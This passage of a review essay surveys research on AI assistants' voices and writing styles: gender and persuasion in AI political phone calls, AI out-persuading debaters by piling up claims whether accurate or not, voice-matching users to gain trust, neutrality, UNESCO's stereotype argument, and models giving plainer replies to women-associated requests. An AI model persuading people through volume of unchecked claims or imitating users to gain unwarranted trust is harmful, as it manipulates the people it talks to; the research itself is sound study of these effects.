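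Before the call, the researchers asked participants whether each kind of spending does more harm or good, whether the government should increase or reduce it, and whether it strengthens democracy. They combined the answers into a single attitude score and measured attitudes again after the call.

Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the paper, describes the calls, which lasted two to three minutes. The software converted the participant's speech into text, passed it to GPT-4o, and read the reply aloud in a male or female voice. The AI asked what the participant thought, then gave several arguments for the opposite view. Participants knew beforehand that they would talk to an AI, although it didn't introduce itself as one.

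The researchers used 14 synthetic voices with different accents. This avoids the problem with Johan and Johanna in the virtual office, where people might have been reacting to one particular figure.

On average, the calls moved attitudes towards the AI's position, though Век gives no figure for the size of the shift. The voice's gender made no statistically significant difference. Participants changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor. Women changed their views more than men, which fits Combs and colleagues' finding that men are harder to persuade.

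A sample this large can rule out all but a small difference between the voices. If about 2,150 people heard each gender, the smallest difference that would reach statistical significance, in standard deviations, is roughly:

1.96 × √(1/2,150 + 1/2,150) ≈ 0.06

By comparison, the differences that Pias and colleagues found between shopping voices were about 0.4.

GPT-4o replied to whatever each participant said, so its words varied between calls. If people spoke more curtly to a female voice, the model may have answered differently, as the women in the chat experiment did. But any such difference would still have come from the voice, and the overall result includes it.

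### The penalty for female voices

An earlier abstract of the same study, *The Sound of Persuasion*, also reports no overall effect of the voice's gender, but says that female voices, unlike male ones, suffered "important penalties" when they took positions that clash with gender stereotypes. Dolan, describing the published paper, instead stresses that the voice made no meaningful difference.

The null result remained the main finding. According to Век, the published paper still reports a penalty for female voices that argued for stereotypically male positions, but describes it as small and in need of further testing. The penalty comes from an exploratory analysis, in which researchers search subgroups for patterns their main test wasn't designed to detect, so it could be due to chance.

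The two results don't contradict each other. If half of the female-voiced calls had a penalty of 0.12 standard deviations and the other half had none, the average difference would be 0.06, about the smallest the experiment could detect.

Videira and DeAndrea found the same asymmetry in the credibility of feminine and masculine assistants, which is some evidence that the penalty is real. But even if it is, the position the voice argued for may not fully explain it. The AI always argued against the participant's own view, so a female voice that called for more defence spending was talking to people who had wanted less. Those people may respond to women differently from other listeners.

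### The quantity of information

How much an AI says seems to affect persuasion far more than who it sounds like. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Across the first two experiments, the AI raised agreement by 13.9 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did.

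The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes, but the AI still beat them. The researchers then gave 43 of them eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also tested an AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater:

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds before replying | Shift compared with the unrestricted AI |
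|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points smaller |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points smaller |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points smaller |

The restriction removed the AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters and cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasiveness about as strongly as accurate ones.

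This is strong evidence that the amount of text matters, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people. The restriction also made the AI slower, which may have given participants more time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a listener may be more likely to hear one that appeals to them. People may also assume that a case with many arguments is a good one.

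Participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more humanlike than the unrestricted one on a 100-point scale, but it persuaded them less. Any persuasive benefit of seeming human was too small here to make up for the restricted AI saying less.

Hedging doesn't explain the AI's advantage over human persuaders. The AI used fewer hedges, which might have made it sound more authoritative, but it also used fewer words that strengthen a claim. Adjusting for both kinds of word didn't reduce its advantage. However, the researchers didn't vary the hedges at random, so the study doesn't test whether a powerless style makes an AI less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues did vary an assistant's warmth and detected no effect.

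Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Short messages

A speaker's apparent identity could matter more to someone who hears a ten-second advertisement than to someone who hears 37 claims, because the advertisement gives the listener little else to judge.

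Some experiments with advertisements and product descriptions support this. In *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency*, Mohsenin and Munz (2024) ran five studies with 3,684 people, who rated products less favourably when the narrator's voice was gender-ambiguous than when it was clearly male or female. Mohsenin and Munz attribute this to unease, caused mainly by unfamiliarity with such voices. If they are right, the effect should shrink as people get used to the voices. The differences Pias and colleagues found also came from voices reading product reviews.

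But a speaker's identity may not affect how persuasive a short message is. In *Gendered Science Communication*, Liu had 645 Americans hear the same message about climate change from male and female speakers with higher or lower voices. All the speakers changed people's beliefs about equally, though the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

Busby and colleagues' calls were short too. People speak at around 150 words per minute, so a call of two and a half minutes has room for about 375 words from both sides together. Hackenburg and colleagues' unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, and even the restricted one wrote about 350. So the finding that the voice's gender made no overall difference comes from calls in which the AI could say relatively little.

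This may be because most people already have some opinion about defence spending or the climate, but know nothing about an unfamiliar product except what the advertisement tells them. A pleasant or uncomfortable feeling about the voice could then carry over to the product. This is a guess, because none of these studies directly compared familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

### Voices that resemble the listener's

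An average can hide the effect of a voice if different listeners are persuaded by different voices. If women found female voices slightly more persuasive and men found male voices more persuasive by the same amount, the two effects would cancel out in a sample with equal numbers of men and women.

Kimberly Hyun and colleagues studied a closely related match, between the timbre of a speaker's voice and the listener's. Timbre is the quality that distinguishes voices with the same pitch and loudness. The researchers used voice-recognition methods to measure it in 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, a television programme on which entrepreneurs ask investors for money (University of Cincinnati, *UC research*, 2026). Entrepreneurs were more persuasive when they sounded like the investor. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where a campaign addresses thousands of strangers, campaigns did better when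 the speaker's voice was close to the average of the target audience.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the voice. Timbre depends partly on the resonances of the vocal tract, so people who sound alike will often have the same gender and be of similar age, and they may also share a place of origin or other traits. Hyun and colleagues followed up with four experiments using advertisements, and again found that listeners put more trust in speakers who sounded similar or familiar.

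Unlike a human salesperson, who can resemble only some customers, an AI could imitate all of them. The magazine Nautilus points out that a company could reuse samples of a customer's voice in advertisements aimed at that customer.

### Listeners who can hang up

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most experiments on AI persuasion make people listen. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had volunteered for a study and typically stayed for 14 minutes. Someone who gets an unexpected call about defence spending can hang up after a few seconds, having heard the voice but no arguments.

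Identity could therefore affect how many people a caller persuades without making its arguments any more convincing. If people who hang up don't change their minds, then:

average shift = share who keep listening × average shift among those who do

Suppose that 30% of people stay on the line for one voice and 20% for another, and that both voices move those who stay by 5 points. The average effects across everyone called are 1.5 points and 1 point, so the first voice is 50% more effective. An experiment that paid everyone to finish the call would show no difference between the voices.

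The listener's choice also matters when two speakers disagree and there isn't time to check who is right. Anderson-Nilsson and Clayton's listeners were in this position, and some may have used the candidates' gender as a clue to their politics. Americans tend to assume female politicians are more liberal than male ones. Republican women were especially likely to side with Brian on birth control, and the researchers suggest they may have taken him for the more conservative candidate, even when he argued for easier access to the pill.

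## Whether an assistant can avoid reading as someone in particular

A developer who worries about stereotypes might try to build an assistant that doesn't sound like anyone in particular. Whether this is possible depends on what "neutral" means. It has at least three senses:

- No attribution: no listener thinks the assistant sounds like a certain gender, age or status.
- Balance: listeners make attributions but disagree, and their answers average out to the middle.
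- No effect: listeners make attributions, but these are weak and don't change what anyone believes or does.

An assistant can be neutral in one sense without being neutral in the others. Suppose 100 people rate each of three imaginary assistants from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine):

| Assistant | Answers | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 say "neither" | 3 | 0 |
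| B | 50 say "moderately masculine", 50 "moderately feminine" | 3 | 2 |
| C | 50 say "slightly masculine", 50 "slightly feminine" | 3 | 1 |

All three assistants have the same average, but users attribute nothing to A, while their impressions of B and of C each balance out. Only the standard deviations show this difference. Neither number shows whether the impressions have any effect, since C's users might act on faint impressions while B's users ignore strong ones. To find that out, a researcher has to measure something else, such as trust or deference.

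Two real studies had averages near the middle of a seven-point scale, apparently for different reasons. When Wong and Kim showed 100 people a clip of ChatGPT explaining Hegel, the average answer was 0.10 points from the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.60. The squared distances from the midpoint therefore add up to about 37:

100 × (0.60² + 0.10²) = 37

Everyone who chose another answer added at least 1 to this total, so at least 63 people must have chosen the midpoint. That is fairly close to people attributing no gender at all. Fadaei and colleagues' neutral chats also averaged near the midpoint, at 2.73, but the standard deviation was 1.30, which looks more like male and female ratings balancing out. The disagreement probably doesn't come from some people habitually perceiving men and others women, because consistent differences between participants accounted for only about 1%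 of the variation in ratings in the pilot.

An identity can also be obvious and have no measurable effect. In the political phone calls, almost all listeners must have recognized the voice as a man's or a woman's, but its gender made no detectable difference to persuasion overall.

### Neutral faces

A study can find that an assistant's appearance has no effect on users' ratings without establishing whether users attributed a gender to it. In *The design of neutrality*, Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) showed 359 people nine computer-generated faces and told them they wanted feedback on a prototype virtual assistant. In an earlier study, 30 people had judged three of the faces masculine, three feminine and three neutral. Participants rated each face's likeability, attractiveness, agency (such as whether it could lead) and communion (such as whether it could show compassion), and their own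 willingness to interact with it. None of these ratings differed significantly between the masculine, feminine and neutral faces.

Perhaps the participants saw no gender in the faces, but the researchers didn't ask. Reina and colleagues suspect that people assumed by default that all the faces were male. Their evidence is that participants who were more hostile towards men gave higher ratings to all the faces, whatever their gender. This is weak evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, some people may give high answers to every question.

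The evidence for no effect is limited too. The images showed no hair, clothes or body, so the gender cues were subtle. With three faces of each kind, only a fairly large gender effect would stand out from the differences between individual faces.

The researchers had expected the 120 non-binary participants to prefer the neutral faces. Instead, this group rated all the faces, including the neutral ones, lower than men and women did. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to interact averaged 2.77, compared with 4.20 for women and 4.52 for men.

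### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Reina and colleagues note that some researchers think true gender neutrality may be unattainable. The argument for this, extended to age and status, goes roughly as follows:

1. Every utterance uses some forms of language and not others.
2. Listeners associate forms with groups.
3. Listeners categorise speakers even on weak cues.
4. So every assistant reads as someone to somebody.

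The best objection to the first premise is that a choice of form may reveal nothing about the speaker. Almost everyone who is asked for two plus two says "four". A simple model of a listener's guess makes this more precise:

odds of a man after the reply = odds before × P(reply | man) / P(reply | woman)

P(reply | man) is the listener's estimate of the probability that a man would phrase the reply this way. If the listener thinks men and women are equally likely to do so, the fraction is 1 and the reply doesn't change the odds.

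A listener may lean towards one gender before the assistant gives any cues. Suppose that, because of the male default, a listener starts with odds of three to one in favour of a man. A reply with no gender cues leaves those odds unchanged. To make them even, the reply would need wording that the listener thinks is three times as likely to come from a woman as from a man. Removing gender cues and balancing impressions are therefore different design goals.

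Against the second premise, one can object that listeners also associate forms with situations and organisations. Few people picture the author of a train timetable. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, provide some evidence that ordinary prose can be similarly impersonal. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate whether a text sounds more like a specific person or an inanimate source:

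score = log [P(text after "he said" or "she said") / P(text after "it said")]

"Hello!" gets a positive score and computer code a negative one. Web pages scored lower than chatbots' answers, although people presumably wrote most of those pages. So people write a lot of text that doesn't sound like a particular individual, and an assistant could write that way too. Users would then have less basis for inferring its gender and age, but the change would affect status less, because the impersonal prose of a reference book still sounds educated.

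People often infer a gender when none is given. People assumed that an object with the invented name Miuu was a "he" or a "she", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, and *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* found that the supposedly neutral kanji spelling of "watashi" seemed somewhat feminine. But asking people for a gender makes them more likely to assign one. Most of Wong and Kim's participants called ChatGPT male when they could choose only male or female, whereas almost everyone who could choose "neutral" did so.

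Even a scale with a midpoint can prompt people to look for a gender. Fadaei and colleagues told participants to assess the AI's "performed gender identity" and required a rating and a written reason after every chat. One participant chose the midpoint and explained, "Both men and women can enjoy basketball." This sounds more like declining to guess than perceiving someone between masculine and feminine. A non-binary participant qualified a rating with "if we're talking specifically Man/Woman".

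What people write unprompted suggests that they often, but not always, treat an assistant as someone in particular. In the reviews and Reddit posts about voice assistants, most people called Alexa "she", but on Reddit 80% of the pronouns for Google Assistant were "it". People may also correct a first impression. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a theory by Epley and colleagues (2007) that people treat things as human by default and adjust as they learn more about them. Reina and colleagues cite two studies in which ambiguous voices made people less inclined to give a robot a gender.

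A weak version of these premises is enough for the conclusion, which requires only that some users picture a person. If one user in a thousand does, an assistant with a million users reads as someone to a thousand of them. A widely used assistant is therefore unlikely to avoid attributions completely. But it doesn't follow that most users picture anyone, or that those who do picture the same person. The argument also doesn't rule out that the attributions balance out or have no effect.

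### Bare facts and "this system"

A reply that contains only the facts seems least likely to make users infer a gender, age or status. Cheng and colleagues compare three answers to a question about the capital of Malawi. The least humanlike states only that it is Lilongwe. The next gives the name as a question with "maybe", and the most humanlike opens with "Happy to help!" and adds "I'm pretty sure".

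Answering plainly probably makes an assistant seem less human. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,000 conversations. Warmth and cognitive empathy (roughly, understanding what someone else thinks or feels) predicted how humanlike people found a model, but competence didn't.

But sounding less human doesn't necessarily mean sounding less like a man or an expert. Cheng and colleagues also used GPT-2 to score chatbots' answers for other social qualities. For femininity, for example, they compared "she said" with "he said", and for status, verbs such as "commanded" with verbs such as "pleaded". These are the correlations with humanlike tone:

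| Quality | Correlation with humanlike tone |
|---|---|
| Social closeness | 0.87 |
| Status | −0.80 |
| Femininity | 0.47 |
| Warmth | 0.45 |

As answers became less humanlike, they tended to sound more distant, higher in status and less feminine. A developer who removes an assistant's friendliness may therefore make it sound like an aloof expert.

These scores reflect associations in the text GPT-2 learned from. Cheng and colleagues checked them against the judgements of only four students who knew the project. The correlation with femininity is also moderate, accounting for about 22% of the variation. It doesn't show whether the least humanlike answers sound masculine or just less feminine. Fadaei and colleagues' participants found short, direct messages "logical" or "blunt" in the masculine chats, but those models were imitating a person.

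How an answer comes across also depends on its setting. "Lilongwe" has no manner at the top of a page of search results, but the same word can seem curt from an assistant that usually greets people. Cheng and colleagues found that people generally preferred less humanlike answers, except in greetings. They contrast "Hi! How can I help you?" with "State your query." The second greeting avoids "I" and any sign of warmth, but it could still suggest a particular kind of person, such as a border guard.

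An assistant could also remove the speaker from the sentence, writing "this system found two results" instead of "I found two results". Abercrombie and colleagues similarly rewrite a chatbot's reply to a question about enjoying the sun. They change the opening from "As an AI language model, I don't have a physical form" to "Generative language models do not have a physical form", and attribute the claim that people enjoy sunshine to the model's training data.

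The rewritten reply no longer suggests that someone is reporting on their own life. That makes it more accurate but also more formal, and listeners associate formality with certain kinds of people. The formal version of the voice assistant RAVA also avoided "I", but some older adults still compared it to a librarian or a teacher.

### Sounding like an AI

Many readers now recognise tidy lists, balanced paragraphs and closing offers of further help as typical of AI. This style could have acquired its meaning in the way Ochs described for gender. Readers would first associate the forms with a stance, such as tireless helpfulness, and then associate the stance with the chatbots that often take it. In that sense, "sounds like an AI" is a social identity like any other. The question for this section is whether readers infer it instead of human identities or alongside them.

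There is some evidence that seeing an assistant as a machine or tool can keep users from giving it a specific age or gender. Teachers who drew an AI called Phoenix as a machine often gave it no age or only a broad age range. Some Chinese interviewees thought of their assistant as a genderless tool when they were coding or writing papers.

Other evidence suggests that people can perceive a partner as both an AI and gendered. About 90% of Fadaei and colleagues' participants believed that their partner was an AI, yet they gave more feminine ratings when the model had feminine instructions. Participants had to rate gender, but that requirement doesn't explain why their ratings followed the instructions. The models were imitating human writing, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also perceive gender in a style typical of AI.

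The popular idea of an AI may also include human traits. Abercrombie and colleagues cite Cave and Dihal (2020), who argue that people imagine AI as autonomous and powerful, qualities that Western culture often associates with whiteness. A user who thinks of an assistant as an AI may have in mind something like HAL 9000, a computer that is also clearly male.

People also have expectations about how an AI should speak. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry", because AIs "do not feel things". Another objected to an AI that was patronising and pretended to care. Both judged the assistant as a member of a group with its own standards of proper speech, much as listeners judge members of human groups.

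It is probably harder for an assistant to avoid suggesting a status than a gender or age. Users can take advice from an AI without wondering whether it sounds young or female, but they have to decide how far to rely on it. If an answer sounds like an AI wrote it, someone who thinks AIs are brilliant may give it more status for that reason, and someone who thinks they make things up may give it less.

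A direct test would give people the same advice in a typical AI style and in a plain human one, then ask them to describe the writer in their own words before any question mentions gender or age. If readers picture "an AI" instead of a particular kind of person, those who call the writer an AI should mention human traits less often. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

### Functional language and the problem of hedges

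In *Mirages*, Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that it may be preferable for automated systems to use functional language and avoid social features of style, such as pleasantries that convey no information. They also warn against giving a system apparent feelings or a human persona, and cite a recommendation to make synthetic voices recognisably non-human.

They don't promise that this will make a system neutral. They see human-likeness as a matter of degree, and think a dialogue system already has some of it because it interacts, uses language and takes on a role that a person could perform. They accept that people may personify a system even if its developers avoid every humanlike signal they can think of.

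Functional language seems achievable. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gros and colleagues in which people judged 20–30% of the utterances from nine dialogue systems to be impossible for a machine, such as claims to have human experiences. The only exception was a system built strictly for set tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the less humanlike one. The model became less humanlike without doing worse overall on a standard benchmark. Raters preferred its answers for 40% of prompts and the original model's for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance.

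It is less clear how much functional language changes users' behaviour. Inie and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products with or without humanlike language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with humanlike descriptions. The study tested product descriptions, not how an assistant talks, so it is only indirect evidence about the proposal in *Mirages*.

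Hedges complicate the proposal. A system that is often wrong should tell users when an answer is doubtful, and a hedge can make the answer more accurate by doing so. But phrases like "I'm not sure, but" also sound human, and Abercrombie and colleagues warn that hedging "can boost anthropomorphic signals". Developers who remove hedges to make a system seem less human may lead users to trust wrong answers.

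The difficulty may be smaller in practice, because neither kind of hedge made the system in the medical experiment seem more human. Developers could also have the assistant express uncertainty as a number, which needs no "I", although a figure like 70% may make it sound like an expert.

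## Whether an assistant should avoid it, and what it could do instead

A widely used assistant will sound like someone in particular to at least some of its users, but developers can influence how often this happens and whom those users picture. They have at least five options:

| Policy | What users would get |
|---|---|
| Aim for neutrality | As few cues to gender, age and status as possible |
| Let users choose | A menu of voices, styles or characters |
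| Match the user | Wording or a voice close to the user's own |
| Vary the presentation | Different voices or styles for different people or at different times |
| Sound openly like a machine | Wording or a voice that nobody would take for a person's |

A developer can combine these approaches, for instance by including a neutral voice in a menu of voices. Which approach makes sense depends on why it is a problem for the assistant to sound like a particular kind of person.

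### UNESCO's argument about stereotypes

The best-known objection comes from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. In 2019 it published a report called *I'd Blush If I Could*, after the standard reply that Siri's default female voice gave to insults. As UN News' *Are robots sexist?* and other accounts describe it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Companies make assistants female by default and give them submissive replies.
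2. Users treat these assistants as female.
3. Giving orders to an obedient female voice affects how users think of women and speak to them.
4. So companies should stop making assistants female by default.

The first premise was accurate at the time, though the reason is less certain. UNESCO blamed the shortage of women in the field, where they made up 12% of AI researchers and 6% of software developers. *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* (Blakemore, 2024) gives a simpler reason, that most people prefer a woman's voice. Both can be true, since a team with more women might have thought harder about whether to follow that preference.

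Text-only assistants fit the premise less well, because English speakers tend to guess that they are male. But they raise a similar worry, because a male-sounding AI lawyer fits the same stereotypes as a female-sounding AI secretary. Brookings' *Voice assistants have a gender bias problem* cites a 2016 study by Maxus, which found that personal assistant bots were almost all female, while bots for "serious business" such as law and finance were almost all male.

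The second premise is well supported for Alexa and Siri, which most of the people who wrote about them online called "she".

The third premise is the weak one. UNESCO's director of gender equality, Saniye Gülser Corat, stated it as fact, saying that the assistants' "hardwired subservience influences how people speak to female voices". MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study* describes the mechanism as a signal that women are docile, eager-to-please helpers. The signal would do harm only if people treated assistants differently according to gender and then carried the habit, or the belief behind it, over to women.

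There is some evidence of the habit. Neowin's *UN body raises concerns over digital assistants defaulting to female voices* lists acceptance of sexual harassment and verbal abuse among UNESCO's concerns. Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'* reports a 2023 experiment in which 18% of users' interactions with a female agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male agent and 2% for a robot with no gender. The robot's figure may have been so low because it looked like a robot, so a humanlike agent of no clear gender might not do as well. The article also mentions that the feminised chatbot of a Brazilian bank, Bradesco, received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in one year. Without figures for a comparable male chatbot, it's hard to say how many were due to its gender.

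There is much less evidence that the habit carries over to people. *The Human-Computer Interaction@UCD Seminar*, ADAPT Centre's announcement of a talk by the researcher Madeleine Steeds, noted that there was little data on whether using feminine assistants is linked to stereotypical views of gender. Feuer (2026) tested this with 202 people in an undergraduate thesis, *Designed to Please*, and found that whether the AI seemed male or female made no significant difference to how strongly they endorsed gender stereotypes.

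Feuer concludes that one brief interaction is unlikely to reinforce stereotypes, but that the concern remains open. If half of the participants used each version, only a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations or more would have reached statistical significance. A single session would be unlikely to change people's views of women that much, even if ten years of using an assistant did.

A better test would randomly assign a male or female voice to people about to use an assistant for a year, and measure their beliefs before and after. Those beliefs could shift in either direction. For example, someone who consults a knowledgeable female voice every day might come to think of women as better informed.

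UNESCO's conclusion may hold even if the portrayal of women in assistants doesn't change anyone's beliefs. A company can decide not to portray women as servants who don't mind insults, just as a publisher can drop a demeaning picture from a textbook without running a trial first. But this is a stronger reason to change the submissive replies than to change the voice, because an assistant with a female voice that responds firmly to an insult doesn't portray women as docile.

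Ending the female default also doesn't require a neutral assistant. UNESCO asked companies to explore genderless voices, but a mixture of male and female voices would end the default too. Reese (2023), in *Is That Self-Driving Car a Boy or a Girl?*, reports that the researcher Ashley Martin also suggests giving machines roles that go against stereotypes, such as a male robot that assists with nursing or a female one that helps with calculations.

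### The case for sounding like someone

Martin doubts that removing gender is a simple solution, because she and Malia Mason found in 2023 that gender increased people's attachment to technology and their interest in buying it. In one study they analysed Amazon reviews of robotic vacuum cleaners. In two others, participants rated their attachment to male, female and genderless versions of a voice assistant and of Miuu, a self-driving car. Participants said they would be less likely to buy the genderless voice assistant than the male or female one.

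This gives companies a good reason to make their assistants sound male or female, but it's a weaker reason for users to want it. A person may enjoy being fond of a device but also overlook its faults. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes a study in which people enjoyed voice assistants more when the voices were humanlike, and this enjoyment lowered the security risk they perceived. In Martin and Mason's studies, gendered assistants also evoked the usual stereotypes. According to Reese, people said that male voice assistants "got things done" and described female ones as "helpful".

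Some users may want an assistant that resembles them. In Feuer's experiment, both men and women had more emotional trust in an AI of their own gender, and men also found it warmer. Feuer thinks this challenges the idea that a default female voice suits everyone. But people don't want every kind of resemblance. For example, some African American English speakers preferred an assistant that used standard English.

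Another objection is that a "neutral" style may be the style of a dominant group. A developer might remove whatever makes an assistant sound young, rural or Black, but still leave it sounding like an educated professional. Synthetic voices have a related problem. De Cet, Hope and Torre (2026) point out that speech datasets such as RyanSpeech contain only the voices of cisgender women and men, which limits whom a voice built from them can represent.

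### Neutral voices and voice menus

UNESCO proposes neutrality, and Costa (2023), in *I'm a virtual assistant so I don't have pronouns the way people*, describes a similar proposal by Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy, who want designers to explore fluid or ambiguous genders instead of copying masculine and feminine traits. Neutrality need not reduce users' trust. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) cites experiments in which gender-ambiguous voices had no effect on trust, although Mohsenin and Munz later found that such voices made people uneasy about products.

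The larger difficulty is that listeners keep assigning genders, even to a voice meant to be neutral. In 2022 Apple added Quinn, a voice it announced as gender neutral, to Siri in American English only. *New study! 🎉 How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025) reports that listeners tended to rate Quinn as more female-sounding, especially when they saw a portrait of a woman at the same time, although the portraits were irrelevant to their task.

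This is better evidence than the German experiment with airplanes and penguins for Sutton's view that listeners infer gender from context. A developer who wants a gender-neutral assistant would need a neutral name, icon and picture on the box as well as a neutral voice.

Companies can also leave the decision to users. In 2021 Apple began asking English-speaking users to pick a Siri voice when they set up a device, instead of assigning a default. This ended the female default without requiring a voice that nobody hears as gendered. But if Blakemore is right that most people prefer a woman's voice, most will pick one, and the pattern UNESCO objected to will continue through users' own choices.

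*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes another problem with menus. A faculty member asked the developers of an AI agent to offer a female voice as an alternative to the default. The developers objected that if two agents had the same personality but different voices, people could choose only by gender, which risked turning the choice into "a referendum on gender". They proposed giving any second agent its own personality. They saw a risk in this too, because a designer could build in a stereotype by making the female character warmer or more deferential.

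A text assistant's menu could label styles with words such as "brief" or "chatty", without attaching names or faces. Some users would still think of the brief one as a man, but the company wouldn't have suggested it.

An assistant's answer to a question about its gender is separate from how it sounds. In 2023 ChatGPT and Google's Bard both replied, "I do not have a gender," according to Reese. Siri gave a similar answer in 2021, but Abercrombie and colleagues found that most users still called it "she".

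### Random voices and machine-like voices

Varying an assistant's presentation would stop it from always portraying the same kind of person. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* mentions a proposal that assistants choose a voice at random or switch between several. A user who hears both male and female voices take the same orders has less reason to associate obedience with either gender. The review adds that voice isn't the only cue to an assistant's gender, so users might hear a male-voiced Alexa as a woman with an unusually deep voice.

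It matters how often the voice changes. If the software picks one voice for each customer and keeps it, half of the customers always hear an obedient woman and the other half an obedient man, so the voices are balanced across all customers but not for any one of them. If the software picks again every morning, each customer hears both, but the assistant seems to have been replaced overnight. People who rely on a familiar voice, such as some people with dementia, might find that distressing.

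Assigning voices at random for a long period would also produce the evidence that UNESCO's causal premise lacks, because researchers could survey willing customers and compare those who got different voices.

Abercrombie and colleagues suggest in *Mirages* that assistants should use functional language and recognisably non-human voices. The main benefit is that users are less likely to forget they are talking to a machine. If the result KU News describes also holds in reverse, people will enjoy an obviously synthetic voice less and be more alert to security risks. That would make such a voice a good choice for a bank's assistant but a poor one for software that reads novels aloud. Sounding like a machine also does little to stop users from inferring status, since they may take a machine for an expert.

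### Matching the user

Assistants already match their users' style to some extent, whether or not their developers chose this. Lai and Tang's interviewees noticed ChatGPT picking up their emojis and slang.

Suppose one person writes, "Hiii, any idea how often I should water my lovely little cactus?" and another writes, "Cactus watering frequency, winter." If the assistant copies their styles, it will sound like a chatty friend to the first person and a brisk technician to the second. A developer who asked them both what kind of person the assistant sounds like would get different answers.

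Matching a user's style can make an assistant pleasant to talk to, and it spares people from a standard style that isn't theirs. But it can sound like a caricature, as some people felt about the imitations of their dialect. If listeners trust speakers who sound like them, matching could also make an assistant more persuasive for no good reason. A more serious problem arises if the user's style affects the quality of the help.

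### Replies to language associated with women

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether it does. They had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for help with e-mails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used more hedges, tag questions, adjectives such as "lovely", and words such as "we" and "our", all of which earlier research associates with women. The other was direct and used "I" and neutral adjectives. For example, the direct version of one request began "Compose an email", and the other version began "Let's compose an email together".

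GPT-4 and Gemma, Mistral and Llama models then answered the requests. Replies to the women-associated versions tended to be less formal and easier to read, with shorter words. The differences were clearest for e-mails and job applications and weakest for resignation letters, of which there were only 27. Word counts differed significantly only in GPT-4's e-mails, though the abstract describes the replies to the women-associated versions as shorter. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

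A plainer reply isn't necessarily worse, and many office e-mails would improve if they were less formal. Some of the difference may also lie outside the document, since the reply to "Let's compose an email together" opened by saying the model would be happy to help. But plain wording could hurt a job applicant if the employer takes it for a lack of ability. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reports that when researchers had an AI compare pairs of replies, it usually judged the replies to men-associated requests more authoritative and competent. The AI's judgments may reflect the same stereotypes, so a test with human employers would be more convincing.

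Van Koevering and Field argue that the models' copying of the request's style explains only part of the difference. In GPT-4's e-mails, the formality of the request accounted for 3.7% of the variation in the formality of the reply. For measures of complexity such as word count and readability, the figure was at most about 34%.

Low figures like these don't rule out copying. Replies vary for many reasons, such as the subject of the e-mail, so even a sizeable gap between the two versions accounts for little of the total variation. If the two groups are the same size and d is the gap between their averages in standard deviations, the gap accounts for this share:

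d² / (d² + 4)

When d is 0.39, the share is 3.7%, so copying could explain all of a gap that size and still produce the researchers' figure.

Their other evidence is more informative. They checked whether the differences came from hedges, tag questions and similar forms that GPT-4 had copied from the requests, and found that this copying partly explained only a few of the differences. GPT-4 also didn't copy everything, since the women-associated requests contained at least seven times as many polite forms as the others, yet the replies were about equally polite.

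It is unclear whether the models were reacting to gender. When the researchers told GPT-4 to sign each text with a typical man's or woman's name, the name had almost no effect. A simple classifier that read the internal activity of a small Llama model identified the gender of the name 72% of the time and the style of the request 99% of the time. The model's internal activity evidently reflected the name to some extent, but it reflected the wording of the request much more strongly.

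A simple explanation for the plainer letters is that the models respond to tentative and chatty wording, whoever uses it. If they had written plainer letters because they inferred that the user was a woman, a woman's name should have made some difference, but it didn't. Women would still get plainer replies slightly more often than men, because they hedge slightly more. But the difference between average male and female users would be much smaller than the difference between the two rewritten versions.

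Users could avoid the problem by writing more bluntly, but Van Koevering and Field think it unfair to ask this, especially as people mostly hedge without noticing. Companies could standardise requests automatically, but this might override a style that someone wants. The researchers also tried to change the small Llama model's style by altering its internal activity directly. This worked only within a narrow range, and outside it the text stopped making sense.

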